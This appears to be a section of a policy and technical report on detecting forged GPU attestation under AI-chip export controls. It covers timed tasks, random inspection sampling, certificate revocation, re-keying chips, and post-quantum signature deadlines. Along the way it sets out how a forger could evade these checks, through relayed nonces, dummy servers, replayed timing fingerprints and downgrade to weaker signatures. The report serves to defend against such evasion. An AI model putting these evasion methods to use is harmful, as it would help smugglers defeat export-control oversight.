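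A faster GPU in Shenzhen could make up for the delay. If the task normally takes t seconds and the other chip is s times as fast, the operator saves t(1 − 1/s) seconds. The verifier notices the forwarding only if the network delay is longer than this saving:

delay > t(1 − 1/s).

If the chip is twice as fast and the delay is 25 milliseconds, the task must take less than 50 milliseconds, so the half-second checksum would be far too long. Short tasks need a verifier close to the chips, because ordinary variation in network delay over a long route would hide the difference.

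Distance doesn't help if the other chip is in the same building. If the verifier tests 1,000 identities one after another, a single real GPU can answer for all of them, so the verifier should send all 1,000 tasks at once. An operator with only 500 real GPUs would then need twice the allowed time. The operator could still use unregistered GPUs for the rest, but would have to own or rent that much computing power. Passing the test is therefore valuable evidence of a data centre's size, but much weaker evidence that the registered GPUs are doing the work.

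Timed tasks also do not reveal altered firmware, because a GPU running it can be just as fast. A timed test may still depend on a signature. Ivanov and colleagues' verifier runs inside SGX on the same server as the GPU, and an outsider trusts it because of an Intel attestation report. Someone who had recovered the server's P-256 key could fake the verifier. A regulator would do better to put its own sealed machine in the data centre.

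Small differences between individual GPUs could in principle identify the chip as well. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each processing unit in a GPU takes to reach different parts of memory. The pattern stayed almost constant during six hours of heavy use, and a simple classifier told two GPUs apart every time. The two were different models, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can separate two H100s. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that claim. The pattern is also just a table of numbers, so an operator who had recorded it before selling the GPU could send the old numbers with a little random variation added. The method is better suited to catching a cloud company that quietly swaps a customer's GPU than to catching an operator who has prepared a forgery.

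### Inspecting a random sample

An inspector who opens a server can see whether it contains a GPU, even if its attestation reports are forged. Inspecting every chip would be too expensive, but a random sample is enough to find widespread fraud.

Suppose 1 per cent of the chips an operator has declared are fake. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is genuine is 0.99, and the chance that 300 are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The inspector therefore finds at least one fake with probability

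1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The chance that inspections find a fake depends heavily on the share of fakes but hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so 300 inspections are about as informative for 100,000 GPUs as for 10,000.

| Share of chips that are fake | Inspections for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

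In the Malaysian example, the company might move only 50 of its 1,000 GPUs. Checking five GPUs would reveal the move less than a quarter of the time, but checking 59 would reveal it about 95 per cent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the chips, at random and from the full list of declared device numbers. The inspector should choose individual chips rather than whole racks, because an operator would probably keep the fakes together. The operator must not have time to bring in a real chip after learning which ones the inspector wants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) therefore recommends short notice and random timing.

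The inspector also has to recognise every fake. If the inspector recognises only 80 per cent of the fakes examined, the chance of finding at least one among 300 chips falls from 95 to 91 per cent. That loss is small if the mistakes are random, but a good disguise could fool the inspector every time.

A recent criminal case shows how that might happen. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. Fortune (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly replaced the real servers in a warehouse with thousands of dummies, and that cameras filmed people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. The dummies allegedly then passed as real in a US Commerce Department audit. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

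One proposal is for inspectors to check the stickers for tampering, confirm that the equipment works and, for more certainty, switch a chip on and have it attest. If somebody has recovered the chip's key, a dummy with a small computer inside could pass that test too. The inspector should therefore put the chip in a test machine they brought and have it complete a timed task as well as attest. A dummy would be too slow to do the task itself and, with no outside connection, could not get another computer to do it. A different genuine GPU would be fast enough but could not sign with the registered chip's key.

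This test catches both emulated chips and clones. The real chip now measures its own firmware and signs the result, so the test may also expose unapproved firmware unless the operator had time to reinstall the approved version first.

Sending the chips to the inspector may be cheaper. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security select chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. It would be fairly weak against a buyer in Shenzhen, who could fly a single chip to Kuala Lumpur within a day. Doing so repeatedly, though, would be expensive and risk discovery at customs.

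They expect the burden on owners to be small because data centres replace failed GPUs anyway. This is true if requests are rare, but 300 requests a year to an operator with 10,000 GPUs would be more than six times the about 45 replacements that the supercomputing centre's failure rate implies.

### False alarms from honest chips

A failed check doesn't prove forgery. In one notice, NVIDIA says it repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the chip's fuses and therefore its measurements. Drivers older than version r550.127.05 did not recognise the change, so attestation reported a mismatch on genuine GPUs with no security problem. NVIDIA listed five affected driver versions and told customers to upgrade.

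An emulated chip would not have shown this mismatch, because its operator would have copied the approved measurements. A mismatch of this kind is therefore weak evidence of forgery and may even suggest that the chip is real. A verifier that rejected every GPU with a mismatch would have shut out honest owners of repaired chips. An earlier version of NVIDIA's verification result listed the mismatched records with their measured and expected values, which would help someone find an innocent explanation. The current version gives only success or failure.

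Timed tasks produce some false alarms. Ivanov and colleagues report a rate of about 0.5 per cent for their checksum. In a fleet of 10,000 genuine GPUs tested daily, that would be 50 false alarms a day. If ten of the GPUs were fake, only about one alarm in six would be real. Repeating the test removes most false alarms, since three random failures in a row on the same GPU would happen only about once in two years in a genuine fleet of that size. However, an overheated GPU might fail every time, and a repaired one might always be slower in memory tests.

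Computing tasks can also fail because different GPUs round numbers differently. Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025) found in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* that repeating a calculation on another GPU does not reliably give exactly the same result. A verifier should allow for small differences or use whole-number arithmetic, as Ivanov and colleagues did.

A device number that appears in two places may belong to a chip that was sold or sent for repair, and a number missing from the list may mean that the list is out of date. A listed number with the wrong public key is much harder to explain innocently. Unless the list contains an error, someone other than the manufacturer has probably signed the certificate, and the verifier should keep a copy of it and tell the manufacturer at once.

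### The order of the checks and what they cost

A verifier should start with the checks that are quick enough to run on every report. Ordinary signature checks should still come first, because they stop any forger who has not recovered a key.

| Order | Check | When | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signatures, nonce and revocation | Every report | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Device number and key hash against the list | Every report | Less than a gigabyte of storage for ten million chips |
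| 3 | Search for duplicates | Every report | A database that several verifiers agree to share |
| 4 | Timed tasks, sent to all chips at once | At random, perhaps weekly | Half a second of each GPU's time and a verifier nearby |
| 5 | Physical inspection of a random sample | At random through the year | Nearly four months of one inspector's time for 300 chips |

The timed tasks require more from the verifier than from the operator. Ivanov and colleagues needed 21.6 seconds on a large server to check each half-second answer, so checking one answer from each of 10,000 GPUs would take that server about 60 hours. The verifier could shorten this by using its own GPUs. It also needs machines close to the data centres. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers to check chips' locations, and the same servers could probably send the tasks.

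Shavit estimates that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if operators brought them to a central site. At that rate, inspecting 300 chips at each of 100 operators would take 30 inspectors. That is a lot for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as short of money and equipment, but the cost of employing them would be small compared with the value of the chips.

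Avellar and Grunewald would run timed location checks continuously as a first line of detection and keep on-site inspections for risky exports or cases where something looks wrong. This is a sensible way to save money while device keys are secret. Once an adversary can recover the keys, a forged reply looks normal, so it gives no reason to send an inspector. A verifier should therefore set aside part of its inspection budget for chips that have passed every other check.

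## Withdrawing trust and giving chips new identities

Once a check has detected a forged chip, the manufacturer has to stop verifiers from accepting the recovered key. If a genuine chip uses the same key, its owner will also want a new identity for it. Withdrawing trust from one chip is quick, but withdrawing it from a manufacturer's key can disable a whole product line. Issuing new identities is harder because a chip can no longer prove its identity when others may have its key.

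### Revoking one chip's certificate

The genuine GPU and the forger send the same certificate, so both fail attestation as soon as the issuer revokes it. The GPU can still train models, but customers who require attestation will refuse it.

The owner loses less if the recovered key depends on the chip's firmware, because a firmware update then replaces the key. Intel's PCK changes with the machine's patch level, much as AMD's VCEK does, and Intel offers a separate certificate for each level.

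| Recovered key | How to stop the forger | How the honest chip returns |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA L5 or L6 | Verifiers reject the firmware the key belongs to | An update to that firmware gives it a new key |
| NVIDIA L4, or a GPU's identity key | NVIDIA revokes the chip's certificate | It needs a new identity, because this key is permanent |
| AMD VCEK | Verifiers require a newer patch level | An update gives it a new VCEK |
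| Intel PCK | Intel revokes the certificate, or verifiers require a newer patch level | An update gives it a new PCK, which is again P-256 |

Rejecting a firmware version or patch level forces every owner to update because of one compromised key. The new key is also the same type as the old one, so an adversary who could recover the first can probably recover the next.

AMD may find it hard to revoke a single chip. Its root signs the revocation lists, and an ordinary list covers only certificates that its signer issued, so these lists can cover the intermediate's certificate but not a chip's. AMD also makes a new VCEK certificate whenever someone requests one, so a list of revoked certificates could miss the next one for the same key. Verifiers would do better to block the public key, as Chrome did with eMudhra's.

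Saboteurs could also exploit revocation. A company could rent a rival's GPUs for an hour, copy their certificates, compute the private keys and publish them. NVIDIA would have to revoke the certificates because anyone could then sign as those chips. At the illustrative price used earlier, shutting out 1,000 GPUs would cost about $14 million, which few rivals would pay. If an attack that runs on ordinary computers let the adversary reuse most of the work, the price could fall far enough to make sabotage attractive. The saboteur could then repeat it after any repair that kept the same key type.

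### Deciding whether someone has the key

Ordinary attestation results provide no evidence about whether an adversary has recovered a chip's key, because an honest chip and a competent forger would both produce valid reports. If an operator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a particular key has been recovered, that estimate should still be 5 per cent after a month of valid reports.

A chip uses its device keys to sign only reports, certificates and the messages that open an encrypted session, so a signature on any other text, such as "this key is no longer secret", shows that the key exists outside the chip. The researcher Wayne used this method to prove that eMudhra's keys were exposed. A certificate that carries a valid signature but that the manufacturer never issued is equally good evidence that the manufacturer's key is exposed. Unfortunately, a forger who wants to keep forging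 will not provide such proof, so it is most likely to come from honest researchers and saboteurs.

Duplicate device numbers and failed inspections are weaker evidence that someone has computed a chip's private key, because a smuggler may instead have relayed the nonce to a genuine chip elsewhere or extracted the key by physical attack. The manufacturer should withdraw trust from that chip in either case, but only a computed key would cast doubt on every other chip with the same key type. To distinguish these explanations, investigators could check whether the suspect keys belong to chips in machines that nobody could have opened. Ten forged identities using keys from ten well-guarded data centres would strongly suggest that the keys were computed.

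An operator will usually have to decide without any of this evidence. A reasonable rule is to treat a key as recovered once computing it would cost less than the forgeries are worth to an adversary. By Cook's rough figure of $100 million, Intel's P-256 root should already be treated as recovered, since every machine in the hierarchy depends on it. A P-256 key in a single processor should be treated that way only if somebody will send that machine something as valuable as a leading model's weights. NVIDIA's device keys need not be for now, if they are P-384. The operator should review these decisions whenever someone publishes a better attack, and should expect the best attacks to stay unpublished for a while.

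Withdrawing trust from a whole class of machines has a precedent. After researchers extracted SGX keys in the WireTap attack, Phala told the operators on its network to stand down every SGX machine, including the many that nobody had attacked, and planned to rely on TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing instead. Standing down the SGX machines was sound, but the replacement was a poor choice because TDX uses the same type of key, and the TEE.fail attack soon produced forged TDX reports too.

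A manufacturer can also issue a warning instead of a revocation. In April 2026, Intel announced that its attestation service would point to a security advisory when a platform was potentially affected (Intel, 2026). A similar warning about key type would let a hospital keep accepting attestation reports while a regulator stopped accepting them. The warning would have to come from a service whose own signing key was still safe.

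### Replacing a manufacturer's key

Revoking an intermediate or deleting a root disables every chip below it. The chips' own private keys are still secret, so a manufacturer that kept good records can repair this damage without touching the chips.

1. It creates a new root and new intermediates with a stronger type of key.
2. It takes each chip's public key from factory records that the forger could not have altered.
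3. It signs a new certificate for each of those public keys.
4. It delivers the new root to verifiers and makes the new certificates available for download.
5. Verifiers delete the old root, or the manufacturer revokes the old intermediate.

Signing the certificates is quick, but getting the new root into every verifier takes much longer, because many customers run their own software and some never update it. Any verifier that keeps the old root will keep accepting forged attestations.

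If the manufacturer withdraws the old key after issuing new certificates, forgers can use that key during the whole changeover, but if it withdraws the key first, honest chips fail attestation until their new certificates arrive. Verifiers can reduce these failures by continuing to accept any chip whose public key they stored before the recovery, since a forger's newly invented key would not be among those stored.

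The new certificates may not fit in the space that held the old ones. A signature from ML-DSA-87, the largest version of the main post-quantum signature scheme, is 4,627 bytes, compared with about 100 for P-384. NVIDIA writes the L4 certificate into a networking device's protected memory at the factory, so a verifier would probably have to fetch the new one from a server instead of reading it from the device.

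If the manufacturer has no reliable factory records, it cannot tell its own chips from invented ones and has to enrol each chip again. Even with good records, this repair only forces the adversary to recover each chip's key separately. If the adversary could recover the manufacturer's P-384 key, it can also recover the P-384 keys in the chips, so the chips will eventually need new keys of their own.

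### Why a chip cannot introduce its own new key

A chip can move to a post-quantum key by generating one, signing the new public key with its old private key and sending the result to the manufacturer. Companies routinely replace keys this way, but the method works only while nobody else has the old private key.

If an adversary has recovered a GPU's P-384 key, the manufacturer can't tell whether a new public key with a valid signature from the old key came from the GPU or the adversary. Asking the sender to sign a nonce with the new private key doesn't help, because whoever made the new key can do that. If two new keys arrive for the same chip, the manufacturer knows something is wrong but not which one is the GPU's. If only the adversary's key arrives, the manufacturer will probably accept it.

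Enrolling chips like this could make the forgery permanent. The company in the Malaysian example could use its 1,000 recovered keys to register 1,000 post-quantum keys that it keeps on an ordinary server. Its false chips would then have genuine post-quantum certificates, so retiring P-384 would no longer expose them.

Something other than the old signature therefore has to link the new key to the chip.

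An inspector with physical access to the chip can put it in a trusted test machine, load current firmware, have the chip generate a new key, and read the public half directly. The inspector also has to examine the board. A timed task is not enough, because a small hidden computer could answer for the GPU while the GPU did the calculation. This method needs no previously established secret, but it does need firmware that keeps the new private key inside the chip, so it fails if someone has also recovered the manufacturer's firmware signing key. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, enrolling 100,000 GPUs would take 100 inspectors a year. Chips sent to embassies for checking under Avellar and Grunewald's plan could be enrolled on the same visit.

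After TEE.fail, Elod asked on Intel's user forum (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*) whether Intel's recovery procedures could be combined with a physical audit and sealing by lock and key. This is sensible if the old key was extracted, because the seal keeps another thief away from the new key. It would not protect a new P-256 key from anyone who can compute it from the certificate.

**A secret shared at manufacture.** If the factory recorded a secret K that is also inside the chip, the chip can send its new public key with a code computed from K, the new key and a nonce:

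code = H(K, new public key, nonce),

where H is a keyed hash. The manufacturer computes the same code and compares the two. An adversary who has only the old signing key cannot produce it, even with a quantum computer. The manufacturer may not even need to contact the chip. An ML-DSA key pair grows out of a 32-byte starting value, so if the chip and the manufacturer both calculate that value from K, the manufacturer can work out the new public key on its own and issue the certificate.

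AMD is probably best placed to give its chips new identities, since its servers must already hold data from which they derive each chip's public keys. Intel could do it for machines whose root keys it stores, but not for those whose owners chose to have the keys discarded. It may be impossible for the H100 because its fuses apparently hold the identity key itself, so NVIDIA would need a second secret that it had also recorded.

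The database is a weakness because a thief who copied it could enrol as any chip in it, with no extra work for each chip, and outsiders could not rule this out. The method also fails for chips whose secret has been extracted through a hardware flaw, like the AMD processor that Shen and Qin attacked.

A chip can vouch for its new key by signing it with the old one, provided it does so before anyone could feasibly have recovered the old key. The manufacturer records the new key now, publishes a hash of the whole record so that nobody can add to it later, and keeps the record until it is needed. This is by far the cheapest method for a large fleet, because the chips can enrol over the network during an ordinary attestation.

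Using a chip's old key to sign its new one is safe only if it happens before an attacker can recover the old key, so verifiers need to know when that became possible. Anthropic reportedly found an elliptic-curve weakness about two months before it became public, and the NSA may have known of one for years. A P-256 signature made today is therefore doubtful evidence for a new key, at least where a rich state might want to interfere. A P-384 signature still seems reliable. NVIDIA's customers would gain most from enrolling new keys early, but only if NVIDIA's chips can create a post-quantum key before a quantum computer can break their current ones.

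### What firmware can change and what is fixed in silicon

A firmware update can add a new signature algorithm, a new report format and new keys for the upper layers of the chain, but it can't change the boot code that runs first, the secrets in the fuses, or the circuits that control which parts of the chip can read those secrets.

This limits what an update can achieve on a chip like BlueField-3. New firmware could sign reports with ML-DSA, but the layer below would certify the new key with its own P-384 key, which is certified in turn by the layer beneath it, down to the permanent L4 key. A forger who recovered the L4 key could certify their own ML-DSA key, so the chain would be no stronger than before, even though every report would have a post-quantum signature.

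On a chip that follows DICE, an update could do better by deriving the new key from the secret value that the firmware receives at startup, because computing a P-384 private key from its certificate doesn't reveal that value. The boot code would still not certify the new key, so the manufacturer would have to vouch for it with a factory secret or early enrolment. The chip's small security processor would also need enough memory and speed to run ML-DSA.

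When a device's firmware can't be updated after manufacture, owners may have to replace the device to fix or upgrade it. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, describes one such device, the YubiKey, which is used to sign in to websites. When researchers found a flaw in its Infineon chip in 2024, owners had to replace the device to get a hardware-level fix. They will have to replace it again for post-quantum signatures, because the version in development uses a new security chip. TPMs are often similarly restricted. Garrett says most models more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256, but that a weak key in hardware may still be safer than a strong one on a disk, as long as computing the weak key is harder than extracting the strong one.

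Caliptra 2 is the clearest example of hardware that avoids the problem, though only for chips built with it. It is an open-source design for the security block that starts a data-centre chip and holds its identity. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. Caliptra 2's boot code derives two permanent identities from the chip's secret, one with a P-384 key and one with an ML-DSA-87 key, and the layers above also have keys of both types. The manufacturer can certify both identities at the factory, so neither key is needed to certify the other. An owner can also add fresh randomness to one layer's secret after delivery. This changes the keys above the permanent identities, but someone still has to certify the new keys.

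The protocol's messages must also carry the new signatures. SPDM, the protocol the H100 uses to communicate with the processor, added post-quantum signatures and key exchange in version 1.4. At the start of each connection, the two devices select algorithms that both support. Supporting version 1.4 does not show that a device has a post-quantum identity, because its makers may have implemented the new messages but kept the old keys.

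Intel has announced the most but given little detail. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel will end SGX after Diamond Rapids, its next generation of server processors, and concentrate on TDX. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, writes that Intel is working on post-quantum cryptography and better attestation for TDX, but gives no date or algorithm. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, notes that Diamond Rapids is due in 2027.

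The end of SGX will probably force the change. On current machines, the program that signs TDX reports runs inside SGX, so a processor without SGX needs another way to sign them. The generation after Diamond Rapids would be the natural place to introduce a new identity key. Intel's *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands* still describes attestation with ECDSA. Intel (2023) gives the TDX report a 64-byte field for a P-256 signature, which is far too small for an ML-DSA signature.

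Intel's platform security report also lists "post-quantum ready" memory encryption and microcode authentication (Intel, 2026), but neither changes the key that signs an attestation report. The first protects data in memory, and the second lets a processor check that an update to its internal code came from Intel. Buyers could easily mistake these features for protection against forged attestation.

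For NVIDIA and AMD, the type of device key in each product matters more than the company's work on Caliptra. NVIDIA's switch trays and AMD's SEV-SNP processors attest with P-384 keys. A buyer comparing new models should ask each company whether the permanent identity and every certificate above it use post-quantum keys. Post-quantum firmware signatures don't protect that identity or its certificates.

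### Why verifiers must refuse the old signature

Suppose NVIDIA gives every new GPU both a P-384 and an ML-DSA key, and its verifier accepts a report signed with either. A forger who has recovered the P-384 key simply leaves out the ML-DSA signature. The chip has a stronger key, but the forger never has to deal with it. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of recovering the two keys, the cost of a forgery depends on the verifier's rule:

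- either signature is enough: the smaller of C₁ and C₂
- both signatures are required: C₁ + C₂.

Valsorda argues that authentication in general is secure only once no vulnerable trust anchor is left. For AI chips, these anchors include old roots in forgotten copies of a verifier, and the keys that sign reference values, revocation answers and verification tokens. The companies can replace these signing keys on their own servers, so they have little excuse for waiting until the hardware changes.

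Requiring both signatures adds a few kilobytes to each report, but it also provides worthwhile protection against a flaw in ML-DSA. Anthropic's lattice results in November 2026 did not break ML-DSA in practice, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that they left the company "somewhat less confident" in ML-DSA's mathematics over the long run.

SPDM's negotiation doesn't solve the problem either. The chip signs the negotiation, so a third party can't remove the stronger algorithm unnoticed. But a forger with the chip's P-384 key can claim to support nothing newer and sign the record of that conversation.

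A forger may also pretend to have an older chip. If a verifier requires ML-DSA from new models but still accepts H100s with P-384 alone, a forger with a recovered P-384 intermediate key can create identities for H100s that don't exist. The register of chips should record which signature scheme each chip must use, and the verifier should reject a weaker signature even if it is valid. For chips that will never have a post-quantum key, the regulator has to choose a date after which a signature alone is no longer enough, and rely on inspections and timed tasks instead.

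Owners often can't choose which algorithm is used. Petersson notes that newer YubiKeys support P-384, but a website offers the algorithms it accepts, and the user can't force it to use a stronger one. An attestation customer who receives only a verdict is in a similar position, because the verdict may not show which type of key the verifier accepted.

### The official deadlines and the life of a chip

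The NSA's December 2026 guidance tells operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. As stopgaps, it names 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 for root keys when operators update their infrastructure, and it accepts 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment needs it. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency might have named them even without a new attack. Their inclusion is therefore only weak evidence that anyone has tested them against the latest discoveries.

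For AI servers, the stopgaps would change only Intel's certificate chain. NVIDIA's keys are probably P-384 already, and AMD's RSA-4096 exceeds the minimum. Intel could create P-384 authorities and re-sign its existing machines' P-256 keys. If the rumoured attack is real, this would again stop attackers from forging attestations from Intel machines that don't exist, but each real machine's key would remain as weak as before. None of the stopgaps would protect against a large quantum computer.

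Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Slides by Stern (2026), published by the National Cryptologic Foundation, give the later deadlines for those systems. An executive order of June 2026 sets the dates for other federal agencies.

| Date | National security systems | Other federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must be quantum-resistant | |
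| 2030 | All equipment should be capable of it | High-value and high-impact systems change their key exchange |
| 2031 | All systems should be using it | The same systems change their digital signatures |
| 2035 | | The rest of the migration ends |

Otto writes that the executive order moved the federal deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030, but Matishak and Martin report the staged dates in the table. Their version is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and accounts for the 2030 date. Attestation depends on signatures, so the relevant date is 2031.

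AI chips bought now will still be working in the early 2030s. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, so a GPU installed in January 2027 would be in use until 2032 or 2033, and a second owner might keep it longer. Intel's last SGX processors will start reaching customers in 2027, and Tom's Hardware reports that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

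A buyer can compare the dates directly. If a chip enters service in year B and stays for L years, and adversaries can afford to recover its key from year R, the key fails before the chip retires when

B + L > R.

For a chip bought in 2027 and kept for six years, the left side is 2033. That is also the latest year in Dallaire-Demers and colleagues' forecast for the 256-bit problem, and breaking P-384 would take only about 50% more logical qubits. If the slowest forecast is right, a P-384 chip sold today might be retired barely in time, but its owner would have no margin, and replacing a fleet takes years.

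The NSA warns that failing to buy quantum-resistant equipment now could "require costly hardware replacement", as Matishak and Martin report, and its advisory tells operators to identify equipment they can't patch. A GPU with a permanent P-384 identity is in that category. An agency can still buy one for work that doesn't depend on attestation, but it should plan for the year when the GPU's attestation reports can no longer be trusted.

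None of these deadlines applies to the data centres that matter for export controls. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) covers systems that federal agencies own or operate, and the NSA's dates cover national security systems. A private cloud company in Malaysia could install GPUs with P-384 identity keys in 2030 without missing any deadline. If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department could close this gap by requiring a post-quantum device identity in the security mechanisms it approves, and by refusing the old signature from any chip that has a post-quantum identity.
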